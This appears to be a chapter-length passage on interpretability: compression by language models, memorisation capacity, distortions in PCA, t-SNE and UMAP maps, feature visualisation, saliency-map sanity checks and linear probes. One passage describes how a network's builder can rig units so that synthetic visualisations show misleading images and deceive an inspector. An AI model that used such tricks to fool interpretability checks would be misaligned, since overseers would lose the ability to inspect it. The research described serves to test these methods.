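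In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on text from sources of this kind and found a linear map from the activations to the belief states. The fractal appeared in the residual stream. The activations also contained more information than the model needed to predict the next token. In the coin-flip language, the first digit of a block doesn't affect the odds for the second but does affect the odds for the third, and the transformer's activations separated such cases. For that language, the information was spread over several layers.

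Belief states explain shapes that no table of word pairs could produce, but the researchers could calculate the expected shape only because they had designed the source. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind English text. By contrast, the expected shapes for months, years and family trees follow from counts that anyone can make on Wikipedia.

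## How much a network compresses, and what is lost

The two-dimensional embedding of the seasons kept their order and lost most of what they had in common. Language models lose far more information, and people often describe them as compressed copies of their training data. "Compression" can mean three things here. Training compresses data into the weights. Engineers compress the file of weights to save memory. A researcher who sums up thousands of weights in one sentence compresses them into an explanation. Success at one of these doesn't imply success at the others.

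### Prediction as compression

The higher the probability that a language model gave to the token that came next, the fewer bits it takes to record that token. A token with probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 1/2 and 2 bits for p = 1/4. Here is the phrase "once upon a time" with made-up probabilities, treating each word as a token:

| Word | Probability given the words before it | Cost in bits |
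|---|---|---|
| once | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| upon | 1/4 | 2 |
| a | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| time | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The total is about 12.1 bits. As plain text, at 8 bits per character, the phrase takes 128.

Arithmetic coding uses the model's probabilities to encode the text as an actual file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first words in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to "once", which is 1/1,024 wide, divides that among the possible second words, and so on. After four words the interval is about 0.00023 wide, and 14 binary digits are enough to specify a number inside it. The decoder runs the same model, checks which word's part of the interval contains the number, and recovers the words one by one. Bad predictions make the file longer, but no information is lost.

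Training minimises the average of −log p over the training text, so it also minimises the length of the compressed text. Researchers usually give the loss in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. The 200-million-parameter model in the rotation experiment had a loss of 3.02 nats, so text compressed with it would take up about 4.4 bits per token.

### Text, images and sound

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tried this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), using one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale image patches and recorded speech. Their largest model, Chinchilla 70B, had 70 billion parameters and was trained mainly on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. Gzip and LZMA2 are general-purpose compressors, while PNG is for images and FLAC is for audio.

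| Data | gzip | LZMA2 | PNG or FLAC | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 32.3 | 23.0 | – | 8.3 |
| Image patches | 70.7 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 48.0 |
| Speech | 36.4 | 29.9 | 30.9 | 21.0 |
| Random data | 100.0 | 100.0 | – | 100.8 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla on images (43.4 per cent) and speech (16.4 per cent) than its table of results, but the model does better by either set of figures. Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so it may have contained some of the test text.

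These figures leave out the weights, which the decoder also needs. At two bytes per parameter they add 140 gigabytes, so the compressed text and the weights together take up about 140 times the space of the original gigabyte. A model that large saves space only on enormous amounts of data. But Delétang and colleagues also trained a transformer with 3.2 million parameters on the first tenth of the Wikipedia text. It compressed the full gigabyte to 17.7 per cent of its original size, including the weights, which is better than gzip or LZMA2. When they applied the same small model to the images, the files more than doubled in size, because its predictions suited only text.

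Later work has weakened the result for sound. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) compares Llama 2 models with FLAC on many kinds of recordings and finds that FLAC compresses better in all but two cases. Both exceptions were recordings at 8 bits per sample, the reduced quality that Delétang and colleagues had used for speech. The result for text has held up well enough that *Information Capacity* (2025) uses text compression, relative to the computation required, to compare the efficiency of language models.

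### How many bits a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual training data a model's weights contain, which compressing a file with the finished model doesn't show. They made up as many as 20 million people, each with a gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. These attributes allow about 2 × 10¹⁴ combinations, so specifying one person's attributes takes 47.6 bits. They trained models on English biographies of these people, then used the loss on the names and attributes alone to calculate the minimum number of bits each model must have stored.

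Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none stored more than 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. After some further training, the models could also answer questions about the people these facts described, so they had not simply memorised sentences.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random data instead, which has no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each sequence 704. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 100 bits, it must have stored the other 604. As the researchers added more sequences, the total stored by a model rose and then levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters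 could therefore store about 5,000 sequences. The models in their table average 3.51 bits per parameter and range from 2.86 to 3.94.

More recent measurements also show capacity growing roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the number of bits per parameter differs between studies. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to small transformers that learned random labels, and found 0.785 bits per parameter. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used random sequences of 100 binary digits and found between 0.5 and 1. They counted a sequence only if the model correctly predicted at least 90 per cent of its digits, so partly learned sequences added nothing. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 bits per parameter for an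 adapter, a small set of extra weights that engineers train on top of an existing model. For several other models in that study, the measured capacity on the largest dataset was zero because training stopped before the adapter had learned any sequence well enough to count.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that the relationship is linear. They blame earlier results on short training and poorly chosen settings. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact as many as 40,000 times, and found that the width needed to learn every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, this result concerns width, and their main parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which grows with the number of facts. A 16-bit weight can't store more than 16 bits, so with enough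 facts most of the information must be in that table. Their experiment is a good reason to treat the other figures as lower bounds, but it doesn't show that a whole model can store exponentially more bits than its size suggests.

### Fifteen trillion tokens

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes), or about 0.002 bits per training token. If storing a token exactly takes 4 bits, even with the help of good predictions, the model has room for 7.2 billion tokens, or about one in 2,000, so it can't contain most of its training text word for word. This assumes that the 3.6-bit figure, which comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, also holds for much larger ones, but the conclusion would be the same if the figure were several times too low.

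A network can still contain some of its training text. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that commercial language models can reproduce much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* verbatim when given the first few tokens of its first chapter. A book of 100,000 tokens would need about 400,000 bits, roughly 0.001 per cent of the capacity just calculated. Models are more likely to memorise a passage that occurs many times in the training data. They can also get faster at memorising during training. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the training sequences with new random ones halfway through training, the models learned the new set much faster than the first. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new sequences after seeing them once.

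The new sequences displaced the old ones. To find out where the old ones had been stored, the researchers took the finished one-layer model and put back its MLP weights from before the switch, but kept the attention weights from after it. The model could again predict the old sequences better than chance, which suggests that the MLP had stored much of what was specific to them. But facts don't have to be stored in MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li found that transformers without any MLP layers still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations.

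A model may output a training sentence without having memorised it, because the sentence was predictable. To separate memorisation from generalisation, Morris and colleagues compared each trained model with a reference model that had learned from much more text. If the reference model needs 40 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 25, they count the 15-bit difference as memorised. If the trained model needs 45, they count no bits as memorised.

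With real text, memorisation by this measure first rose with the size of the training set, then fell as the models began to generalise. Loss on new text started to improve at about the point where the training set exceeded the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to store what passages share. With enough training data, the models completed training passages correctly no more often than passages they had never seen.

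### The blurry JPEG

The best-known description of this loss is *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023). It begins with a Xerox photocopier that saved memory by storing similar-looking patches of a page only once. When a German construction company copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, the copy labelled all three as 14.13. The numbers were sharp, so nothing in the copy revealed the error. Chiang argues that ChatGPT similarly keeps an approximation of the web and fills the gaps with plausible text, which would explain why it makes up facts.

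The storage measurements partly support Chiang. Facts that appear less often during training take up less of the model's capacity, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that irrelevant text makes this worse. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge. But the Harry Potter result contradicts Chiang's claim that someone looking for an exact quotation would never find one. A language model may keep one page exactly and lose another completely, whereas a JPEG blurs the whole picture to a similar degree. Loss is also harder to define for text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that a compressed image can be compared with its original, but a model can rewrite a text completely and still preserve its content.

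Chiang raises an objection to his own comparison. Suppose a file contains a million worked examples of arithmetic. The best way to compress it is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and write a calculator program, which could also solve problems that aren't in the file. A compressor that did this would have learned a procedure, but Chiang didn't think GPT-3 had. It nearly always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly, but it got only 10 per cent of five-digit problems right, and its mistakes suggested that it didn't carry the 1. This evidence comes from one early model and doesn't show that networks in general can't learn procedures.

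Song and Ye studied small transformers that did learn one, for division in modular arithmetic, where only remainders count. With the prime number 7, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Averaging nearby answers doesn't work here, because 2 divided by 5 is 6 and 4 divided by 5 is 5, but 3 divided by 5 is 2. The researchers trained transformers on half of the possible divisions for a given prime and tested them on the other half. Many models reached at least 98 per cent accuracy on divisions they had never seen, which a table of memorised answers could not do.

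For the prime 113, memorising the half of the data used for training would take about 43,000 bits, or roughly 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. The smallest models that solved the task had slightly fewer parameters than that. Somewhat larger models had room to memorise all the answers but still generalised immediately, so running out of space can't be the only reason networks generalise. Even larger models memorised the answers first and generalised later. Song and Ye attribute this difference to larger models memorising faster.

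### Do weights look like noise?

Another argument is that a well-trained network must be unreadable. If a compressed file still contains a pattern, such as more ones than zeros, a better compressor can use it to shorten the file. A perfectly compressed file therefore has no patterns left and looks like a series of coin flips. If training compresses data into weights, the weights of a well-trained network should also look like noise.

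Real weights are far from a perfect code, in which every change to the file would change the data it stands for. Allen-Zhu and Li took models that stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter in 16-bit numbers and rounded each weight to 8 bits (quantisation). The models lost almost none of their knowledge, but with 4-bit weights, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues found that training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers increased average capacity by only 9 per cent. In the one-layer model with 331 million direct connections, removing some of the connections improved the predictions, whereas a perfect code would have no harmful parts. Rotating the residual stream also changes the file without changing the function, but this accounts for little of the redundancy. A stream with 4,096 dimensions can rotate in about 8.4 million independent ways, which is 0.1 per cent of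 the number of weights in a model with 8 billion.

Engineers can also shrink the file without changing any weight. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes a method that reduces the file to about 70 per cent of its original size. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size of the number) and seven for the remaining digits. Each exponent contains only about 2.6 bits of information, because most weights are of similar size.

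Random numbers compress in the same way, so this compression is not by itself evidence of a readable pattern. According to *LCT* (2026), a paper on compressing the numbers used in training, the exponents of numbers drawn from a normal curve contain 2.545 bits of information each. Those in the main weight tables of a real language model contain 2.58 to 2.70. Compressing neighbouring weights together helps little, since *NeuralZip* (2026) reports that encoding exponents in groups of four saves at most 0.429 bits per exponent. So weights resemble noise when we look at them one at a time or in short runs.

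The weights may still be readable, because these tests ignore which weights belong to which units. For example, rotating the month vectors in a space of 1,000 dimensions can make each coordinate look random, but it preserves the dot products and therefore the circle. A compressor that reads the numbers in file order can't find that circle. Researchers also have the equivalent of the decoder, since they can run the network on any input, record its activations, and alter one part to see what changes.

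### Short files and short explanations

A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes in the 16-bit format, about 11 after lossless compression and 8 if each weight is rounded to 8 bits. The smaller files are no easier to understand than the original, because all three contain 8 billion weights that perform nearly the same computation.

An explanation can be much shorter than any of these files because it doesn't have to reproduce the weights. The small network from the beginning computes |x₁ − x₂|, and would still do so if we doubled its four incoming weights and halved its two outgoing ones. The rule for modular division fits in a sentence, although the transformers that learned it had tens of thousands of parameters. The rule describes what those networks compute, but someone would still have to find out how the weights compute it.

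Random sequences have no such rule. A million-parameter model may have memorised 3.6 million bits of them. A researcher might find a simple mechanism that stores and retrieves the sequences, but a complete account of the model's behaviour would also have to list the sequences themselves, and that list can't be much shorter than 3.6 million bits. The same is true of the birth dates in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, because they chose the dates at random.

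## What pictures of weights and latent spaces show and hide

People can take in a picture far more quickly than a table of numbers, and researchers have drawn the insides of networks since the 1980s. An accurate drawing of the weights can still be unreadable. Pictures of latent space are often easy to read, but they may show patterns that aren't in the activations.

### Weights as pictures

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as "father", the network had to output the right relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated who was related to whom.

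*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) includes a picture of the weights from the input units for people to six hidden units. Each hidden unit's weights are drawn as two rows of black and white rectangles, with the English people in the top row and the Italians below. The colour of a rectangle shows the weight's sign, and the area shows its size. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded their branch of the family.

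These drawings were readable because there were only 144 weights and each had a named person at one end. The layout also helped, because the researchers knew the family trees and could place matching people above one another. The pattern for generations would have been much harder to spot if the people had been in alphabetical order.

The first layer of an image network is readable for the same reason. Its inputs are pixels, so we can draw each weight at its pixel's position, and the weights form a small image. Suppose a unit takes a three-by-three patch of pixels as input, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. The drawing has a dark stripe on the left and a light one on the right. The unit's total is highest when the patch is also dark on the left and light on the right, so it detects a vertical edge. In trained networks, many first-layer drawings show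 edges at various angles or patches of colour.

This stops working in the second layer, whose inputs are hidden units without labels. Multiplying the weights of successive layers doesn't get back to the pixels, because it ignores the nonlinearity between the layers. In the small network that computes |x₁ − x₂|, the first input reaches the output through h₁ with a weight of 1 and through h₂ with a weight of −1. These cancel, and so do the weights for the second input. The combined drawing would therefore be blank, even though the output depends on both inputs.

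*Visualizing Weights* describes a way around this for image networks. The researcher first makes an image of what each hidden unit responds to, then uses these images as labels, like variable names in a computer program. The weights between two families of units, such as detectors for curves at different angles, can then be shown as a grid of small pictures, with these images labelling the rows and columns. The grid is only as reliable as its labels, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated things has no single good label. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* counts this problem among the main obstacles to reading weights directly.

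### Why a flat map distorts distances

Maps of latent space start from activation vectors instead of weights. A researcher runs the network on, say, 10,000 sentences, records the activation vector at the same place in the network for each one, and reduces each vector to two coordinates.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by projection. The program subtracts the average vector and plots each point's dot products with the first two principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. No other flat projection keeps more of the variance. The circle of months appears in such a plot. But two points close together in the plot may be far apart along the components it leaves out. *Network Approaches for Charting the Transcriptomic and Epigenetic Landscape* notes that PCA is little use for plotting when the variance is spread over many components, since most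 plots can show only two or three.

Some arrangements of points don't fit on a flat page. Three points can all be the same distance apart, as in an equilateral triangle, but a fourth point that same distance from each of them has to lie above or below the page. The best flat layout is a square, whose diagonals are √2 (about 1.41) times as long as its sides. No layout does better, because among any four points in a plane, three form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the side opposite that angle is at least √2 times as long as the shorter of the other two.

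PCA can't pick out a best plane for these four points, because they vary equally in every direction. They form a square when projected onto one plane and a triangle with the fourth point in the middle when projected onto another, which makes one point look central even though all four are equally far apart. Chari and Pachter (2023) point out in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that applying PCA to equidistant points amounts to a random projection, and that the plots show structure and outliers that aren't there. They study gene activity in single cells, but the same mathematics applies because each cell is a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates.

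Equidistant points are a realistic case for latent spaces, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and perpendicular vectors of equal length are all equally far apart. If we draw 10,000 equidistant points on paper, the largest distance will be at least 99 times the smallest. If we draw a disc around each point, as wide as the smallest distance, the discs can't overlap. Together they have the same area as one disc 100 times as wide, so they must spread at least 100 disc widths across, which puts the centres of the two furthest discs at least 99 disc widths apart. Chari and Pachter found that flattening their cell data multiplied the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within groups of cells by 4 to 200.

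They also state that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells within 20 per cent of their original values would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This number is 8·ln(10,000)/0.2², a bound from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which is a theorem about random projections. But the lemma only guarantees that this many dimensions are enough for any data, and a particular dataset may need fewer.

Even a map that gives up exact distances and only keeps neighbours together may need more than two dimensions. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) studied layouts in which neighbours lie close together and all other pairs lie further apart. They proved that for nearly all possible neighbour patterns, the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of points, so two dimensions are not enough for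 large datasets with such patterns. For ordinary straight-line distance, they cite an older theorem that nearly all patterns among n points need at least n/15 dimensions, or 667 for 10,000 points. These results count all possible patterns equally, and in most of those patterns each point is a neighbour of about half the others. The requirement is lower if each point has only a few neighbours, though it still grows with the number of points. Real data can also be much more regular than a typical pattern, so the theorems don't rule out a good map of a particular latent space.

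### t-SNE and UMAP

The most popular programs for such neighbour maps are t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, and UMAP, from 2018. In t-SNE, the program first converts distances in the original space into affinities. The affinity of point j for point i is

exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²), divided by the sum of this quantity over all other points

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The program chooses σᵢ separately for each point, so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50. Averaging the affinities of i for j and of j for i, and rescaling them so that they all add up to 1, gives Pᵢⱼ. On the page, the affinity Qᵢⱼ is proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). The program then moves the points around to reduce

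Σ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ)

This sum becomes large when true neighbours end up far apart. The layout that comes out depends partly on where the points started.

UMAP builds a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbours (15 by default), with links of varying strength. It then arranges the points on the page to minimise the mismatch, measured by cross-entropy, between the strength of these links and the closeness of the points. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* describes UMAP as faster than t-SNE and arguably better at preserving the overall layout.

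Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested t-SNE on artificial data whose structure they knew:

| Data | What the t-SNE map showed |
|---|---|
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | Dramatic clusters at perplexity 2 |
| Two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other | Clusters of about the same size |
| Three clusters of 50 points, one pair five times as far apart as another | Roughly correct spacing at perplexity 50, equal spacing at lower values |
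| The same three clusters with 200 points each | No good result at any perplexity they tried |

The clusters appear equal in size because σᵢ adapts to the local density, so t-SNE expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones. The clusters in random data mostly appear at low perplexity, so comparing plots at several perplexities can show that they are artifacts.

A more basic problem is that, at every setting, the same t-SNE map can come from data with strong clusters or from data with almost none, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. For example, if the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 9 between points in different clusters, adding 99 to every squared distance shrinks each term in the formula for the affinities by the same factor. The division in the formula cancels that factor, so the affinities and the possible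 maps stay exactly the same. But the distances change from 1 and 3 to 10 and 10.39, and the silhouette score, which measures how much further away the nearest other cluster is than a point's own cluster, falls from 0.67 to 0.04.

Bergam and colleagues built an impostor of this kind for a dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two t-SNE maps were almost indistinguishable. The two UMAP maps were also similar, though the clusters were in different places. This insensitivity is useful because t-SNE can filter out independent noise in many dimensions, which adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

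They also tested 2,225 BBC news articles, using 1,024-dimensional vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 artificial points in carefully chosen positions halved the silhouette score of the articles' five topics in the t-SNE map. Adding 1,100 points far from the rest left the topics intact, because t-SNE placed these outliers among the clusters. In a sample of 5,050 users from a financial dataset, t-SNE also placed the 50 fraudulent users among the clusters, although most of the 50 stood apart in a PCA plot. A t-SNE map is therefore a poor tool for finding unusual inputs.

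### Lost neighbours, preserved groups

Chari and Pachter tested t-SNE and UMAP maps of real data by comparing each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the map with its 30 nearest neighbours in the original space. The average dissimilarity between the two sets was above 0.7, on a scale where 1 means no overlap and 0.7 means about 14 shared neighbours out of 30. They also wrote a program that forces data into the outline of an elephant. By two measures based on distances, the elephant was about as faithful as t-SNE and UMAP, or more so. They concluded that such maps are counter-productive even for exploring data.

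Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but disputed the conclusion. They found that a cell's neighbours in the map were of the same type as the cell more than 90 per cent of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62 per cent of the time for the elephant and for PCA. The exact neighbours mostly changed here too, with no map keeping more than 40 per cent of each cell's ten nearest, but the new neighbours were usually of the same type. Earlier researchers had assigned the types partly by clustering, so Lause and colleagues repeated the comparison on simulated data with known types and got the same result.

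The two sets of measurements are compatible. A t-SNE map of a latent space may correctly show that sentences about sport form a separate group from those about business, while the distance between the groups and the order of sentences within them mean little.

Because the layout depends on random choices, running the program several times can reveal unstable patterns, but it can also make false ones look more trustworthy. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. For one dataset of circles in three dimensions, the apparent number of clusters changed from run to run. For a random cloud of points, however, the maps were nearly identical every time and showed the same dense and sparse regions, which came from fitting noise. Adding 1 to 5 per cent noise to the data before each run,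 then taking the median position of each point, made such false patterns less of a problem without much loss of quality.

Other tools mark where a map is unreliable. *FADEx* (2026) describes a distortion score for individual points and compares it with the ratio of local distances on the map to those in the original space. Across seven datasets, the two measures had a moderate or high correlation for both t-SNE and UMAP. The neighbours of one high-scoring point in the original space were scattered widely over the map, while those of a low-scoring point stayed together.

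### Images that excite a unit

Another approach is to ask which input a unit responds to most. For an image network, a program can construct such an input from random noise. At each step it calculates how the unit's activation a would change if each pixel x became slightly brighter, and adjusts all the pixels accordingly:

new x = x + step size × ∂a/∂x

For a first-layer unit, the image that activates it most is the picture of its own weights, because among all images of the same length (as vectors), the one that matches the weights gives the largest dot product. For deeper units, searching for such an image without constraints produces images that look like noise. Researchers therefore add constraints, such as a preference for smooth images, so the final picture partly reflects their choices.

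Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether these synthetic images help people predict what activates units in Inception V1, an image classifier from 2015. Participants saw reference images for a group of units that detect the same pattern across an image, then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated that group. In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. With ordinary photographs that strongly activated the units, they were right 92 per cent of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

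A second experiment, with 23 participants, confirmed the advantage of photographs. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. The synthetic images contained useful information, but the task was easy by design, since one of the two new photographs was among those with the highest activations and the other among those with the lowest. The results don't show how well people could predict a typical activation.

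*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports that units were no easier to interpret in larger networks or in networks trained on more data. The study collected more than 130,000 human responses about 767 units in nine image networks. The newest networks in the study seemed less interpretable than older ones.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a synthetic image can have nothing to do with what a unit normally does. They took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts, and added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. A new unit A combines them, in effect, as

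A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but the constructed image shows a donut. The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer and could even make the images show the Mona Lisa. When they swapped the images of the whole layer in this way, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. In another network, they made the images for all 512 units of a layer nearly identical without affecting accuracy at all. An inspector who relied on such images could thus be deceived by whoever built the network.

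Geirhos and colleagues next tested a network that nobody had tampered with, Inception V1. They made synthetic images for its output units, ran them through the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic image for a class was about as different from photographs of that class as photographs of other classes were. The similarity rose only in later layers. This makes it doubtful that the images explain how the network processes photographs, though they tested only the output units of one network.

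They also proved that, for networks in general, an image that maximises a unit's activation can't guarantee good predictions for other inputs. Suppose two units each take a single pixel of brightness x as input. One outputs x, and the other outputs ReLU(100x − 99). Both output 0 for a black pixel and 1 for a white one, so these two extremes don't distinguish them. At a brightness of 0.9, however, the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't contradict the 82 per cent in the human study. Trained units may often behave more simply than the worst case, but you can't tell from the image alone whether a particular unit does.

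### Heat maps of important pixels

A heat map, or saliency map, highlights the pixels that matter most for one decision. The simplest version colours each pixel by its gradient, the change in the output score for a tiny change in that pixel. For the small network with input (3, 1), the gradient is (1, −1), because raising the first input raises the output and raising the second lowers it. For (5, 5), both hidden units are at zero, and standard software returns a gradient of (0, 0). The heat map would be blank, even though changing either input alone would increase the output.

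Other versions multiply the gradient by the input or average gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one (integrated gradients). Guided backpropagation discards negative values when it traces the gradient back through each ReLU. It tends to produce clean outlines of objects, which look convincing.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested several heat-map methods by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A heat map that depends on what the network has learned should then change completely. Plain gradients changed, and so did GradCAM, a coarser method that uses the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map regardless of how many layers were random. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only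 memorise the answers, and got similar results.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients were harder to judge. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised much of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input, so even a random gradient leaves the image's black areas at zero and its bright shapes visible. An ordinary edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, produced pictures much like some of the heat maps.

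*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this, arguing that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. If an image contains only one object, a good heat map may look like an outline of that object. The new tests used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and the network had to label only one of them. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object and passed. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but the original test still shows that a plausible heat map can come from a network that has learned nothing.

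### When a picture counts as evidence

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and Lause and colleagues want any insight from a map tested in the original data. But *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, finds that researchers frequently use flattened plots to confirm hypotheses as well, in ways that can lead to bias or spurious interpretations.

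A prediction made in advance limits how far people can read patterns into a picture. Suppose someone predicts that the four seasons will appear in calendar order around a circle. Four points can go around a circle in only three different orders if direction doesn't matter, so a random picture has a one in three chance of matching the prediction. For the seven days of the week, the chance is one in 360, and for eleven months (without "May") it is about one in 1.8 million. These odds apply only if the researcher chose the plot beforehand. Someone who looks through 360 unrelated plots of random points has a 63 per cent chance of finding the days of the week in order.

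Random baselines show what a method produces when there is nothing to find. The baseline can be a network with random weights for a heat map, or eleven random vectors of the same dimension for a PCA plot of eleven months. Such vectors are nearly equidistant and vary about equally in ten directions, so the first two components contain about 20 per cent of the variance. If the circle formed by the months accounts for a much larger share, it is a major part of how the months' vectors differ.

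The final check is to measure the pattern in the original space, for example by calculating the cosines between the full vectors for the months. On a circle, January should be closer to February than to March, and closer to March than to July. A t-SNE map can't create or remove this pattern, because the cosines are calculated without it. The cosines describe only how the network arranges the months. To test whether it uses this arrangement, a researcher could move the vector for April to July's place on the circle and see whether the words the network predicts next change accordingly.

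## What probes can and cannot establish

Researchers can check whether the months lie on a circle by computing a few cosines, because the theory predicts that shape. For most properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a sentence is true, nobody knows in advance where in latent space to look. Researchers search for the place by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that learns to predict one chosen property from a network's activations.

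### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a language model represents the tense of a sentence.

1. Run the model on several thousand sentences and record the activation vector h at the same place in the network for each one.
2. Label each sentence as past or present.
3. Fit a vector w and a number b so that w·h + b is positive for past sentences and negative for present ones. The language model's own weights stay fixed.
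4. Test the result on sentences that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat this for other layers and compare the scores.

The formula 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) turns the total, w·h + b, into a probability. With w = (2, −1, 1), b = −0.5 and h = (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), the total is 0.4 and the probability of "past" is 0.60. If the property is a number, such as a year, the total is itself the estimate. Researchers then usually report R², the share of the property's variation that the estimates explain.

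In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. They trained probes to predict the class of each picture from the layers of ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99 per cent of the time. The error was 94 per cent after the first block of layers and fell at nearly every later block, reaching 31 per cent after the last. Training optimizes only the network's final output, so the steady improvement in the middle layers is a by-product. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers later used probes to catalogue a large amount of information in activations, much of it about grammar.

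### Why a high score may mean little

A linear probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d coordinates of w and the number b. It can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, provided the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on). In two dimensions, a straight line can separate any corner of a triangle from the other two, but no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. In 4,096 dimensions, a probe can perfectly fit 4,097 sentences labelled by coin toss, but it would be right only half the time on new sentences.

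Karkada and colleagues saw this effect when they used linear probes to predict years from word embeddings. Giving the probe more principal components made its predictions more precise. But when the number of components reached the number of training years, the training error fell to zero and the error on other years peaked.

A probe can score well on new data even when the network is untrained, because random weights can still produce useful activations. Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. The probe's test error fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent as the digits passed through layers of random weights. A probe's score on a trained network should therefore be compared with its score on the same network before training.

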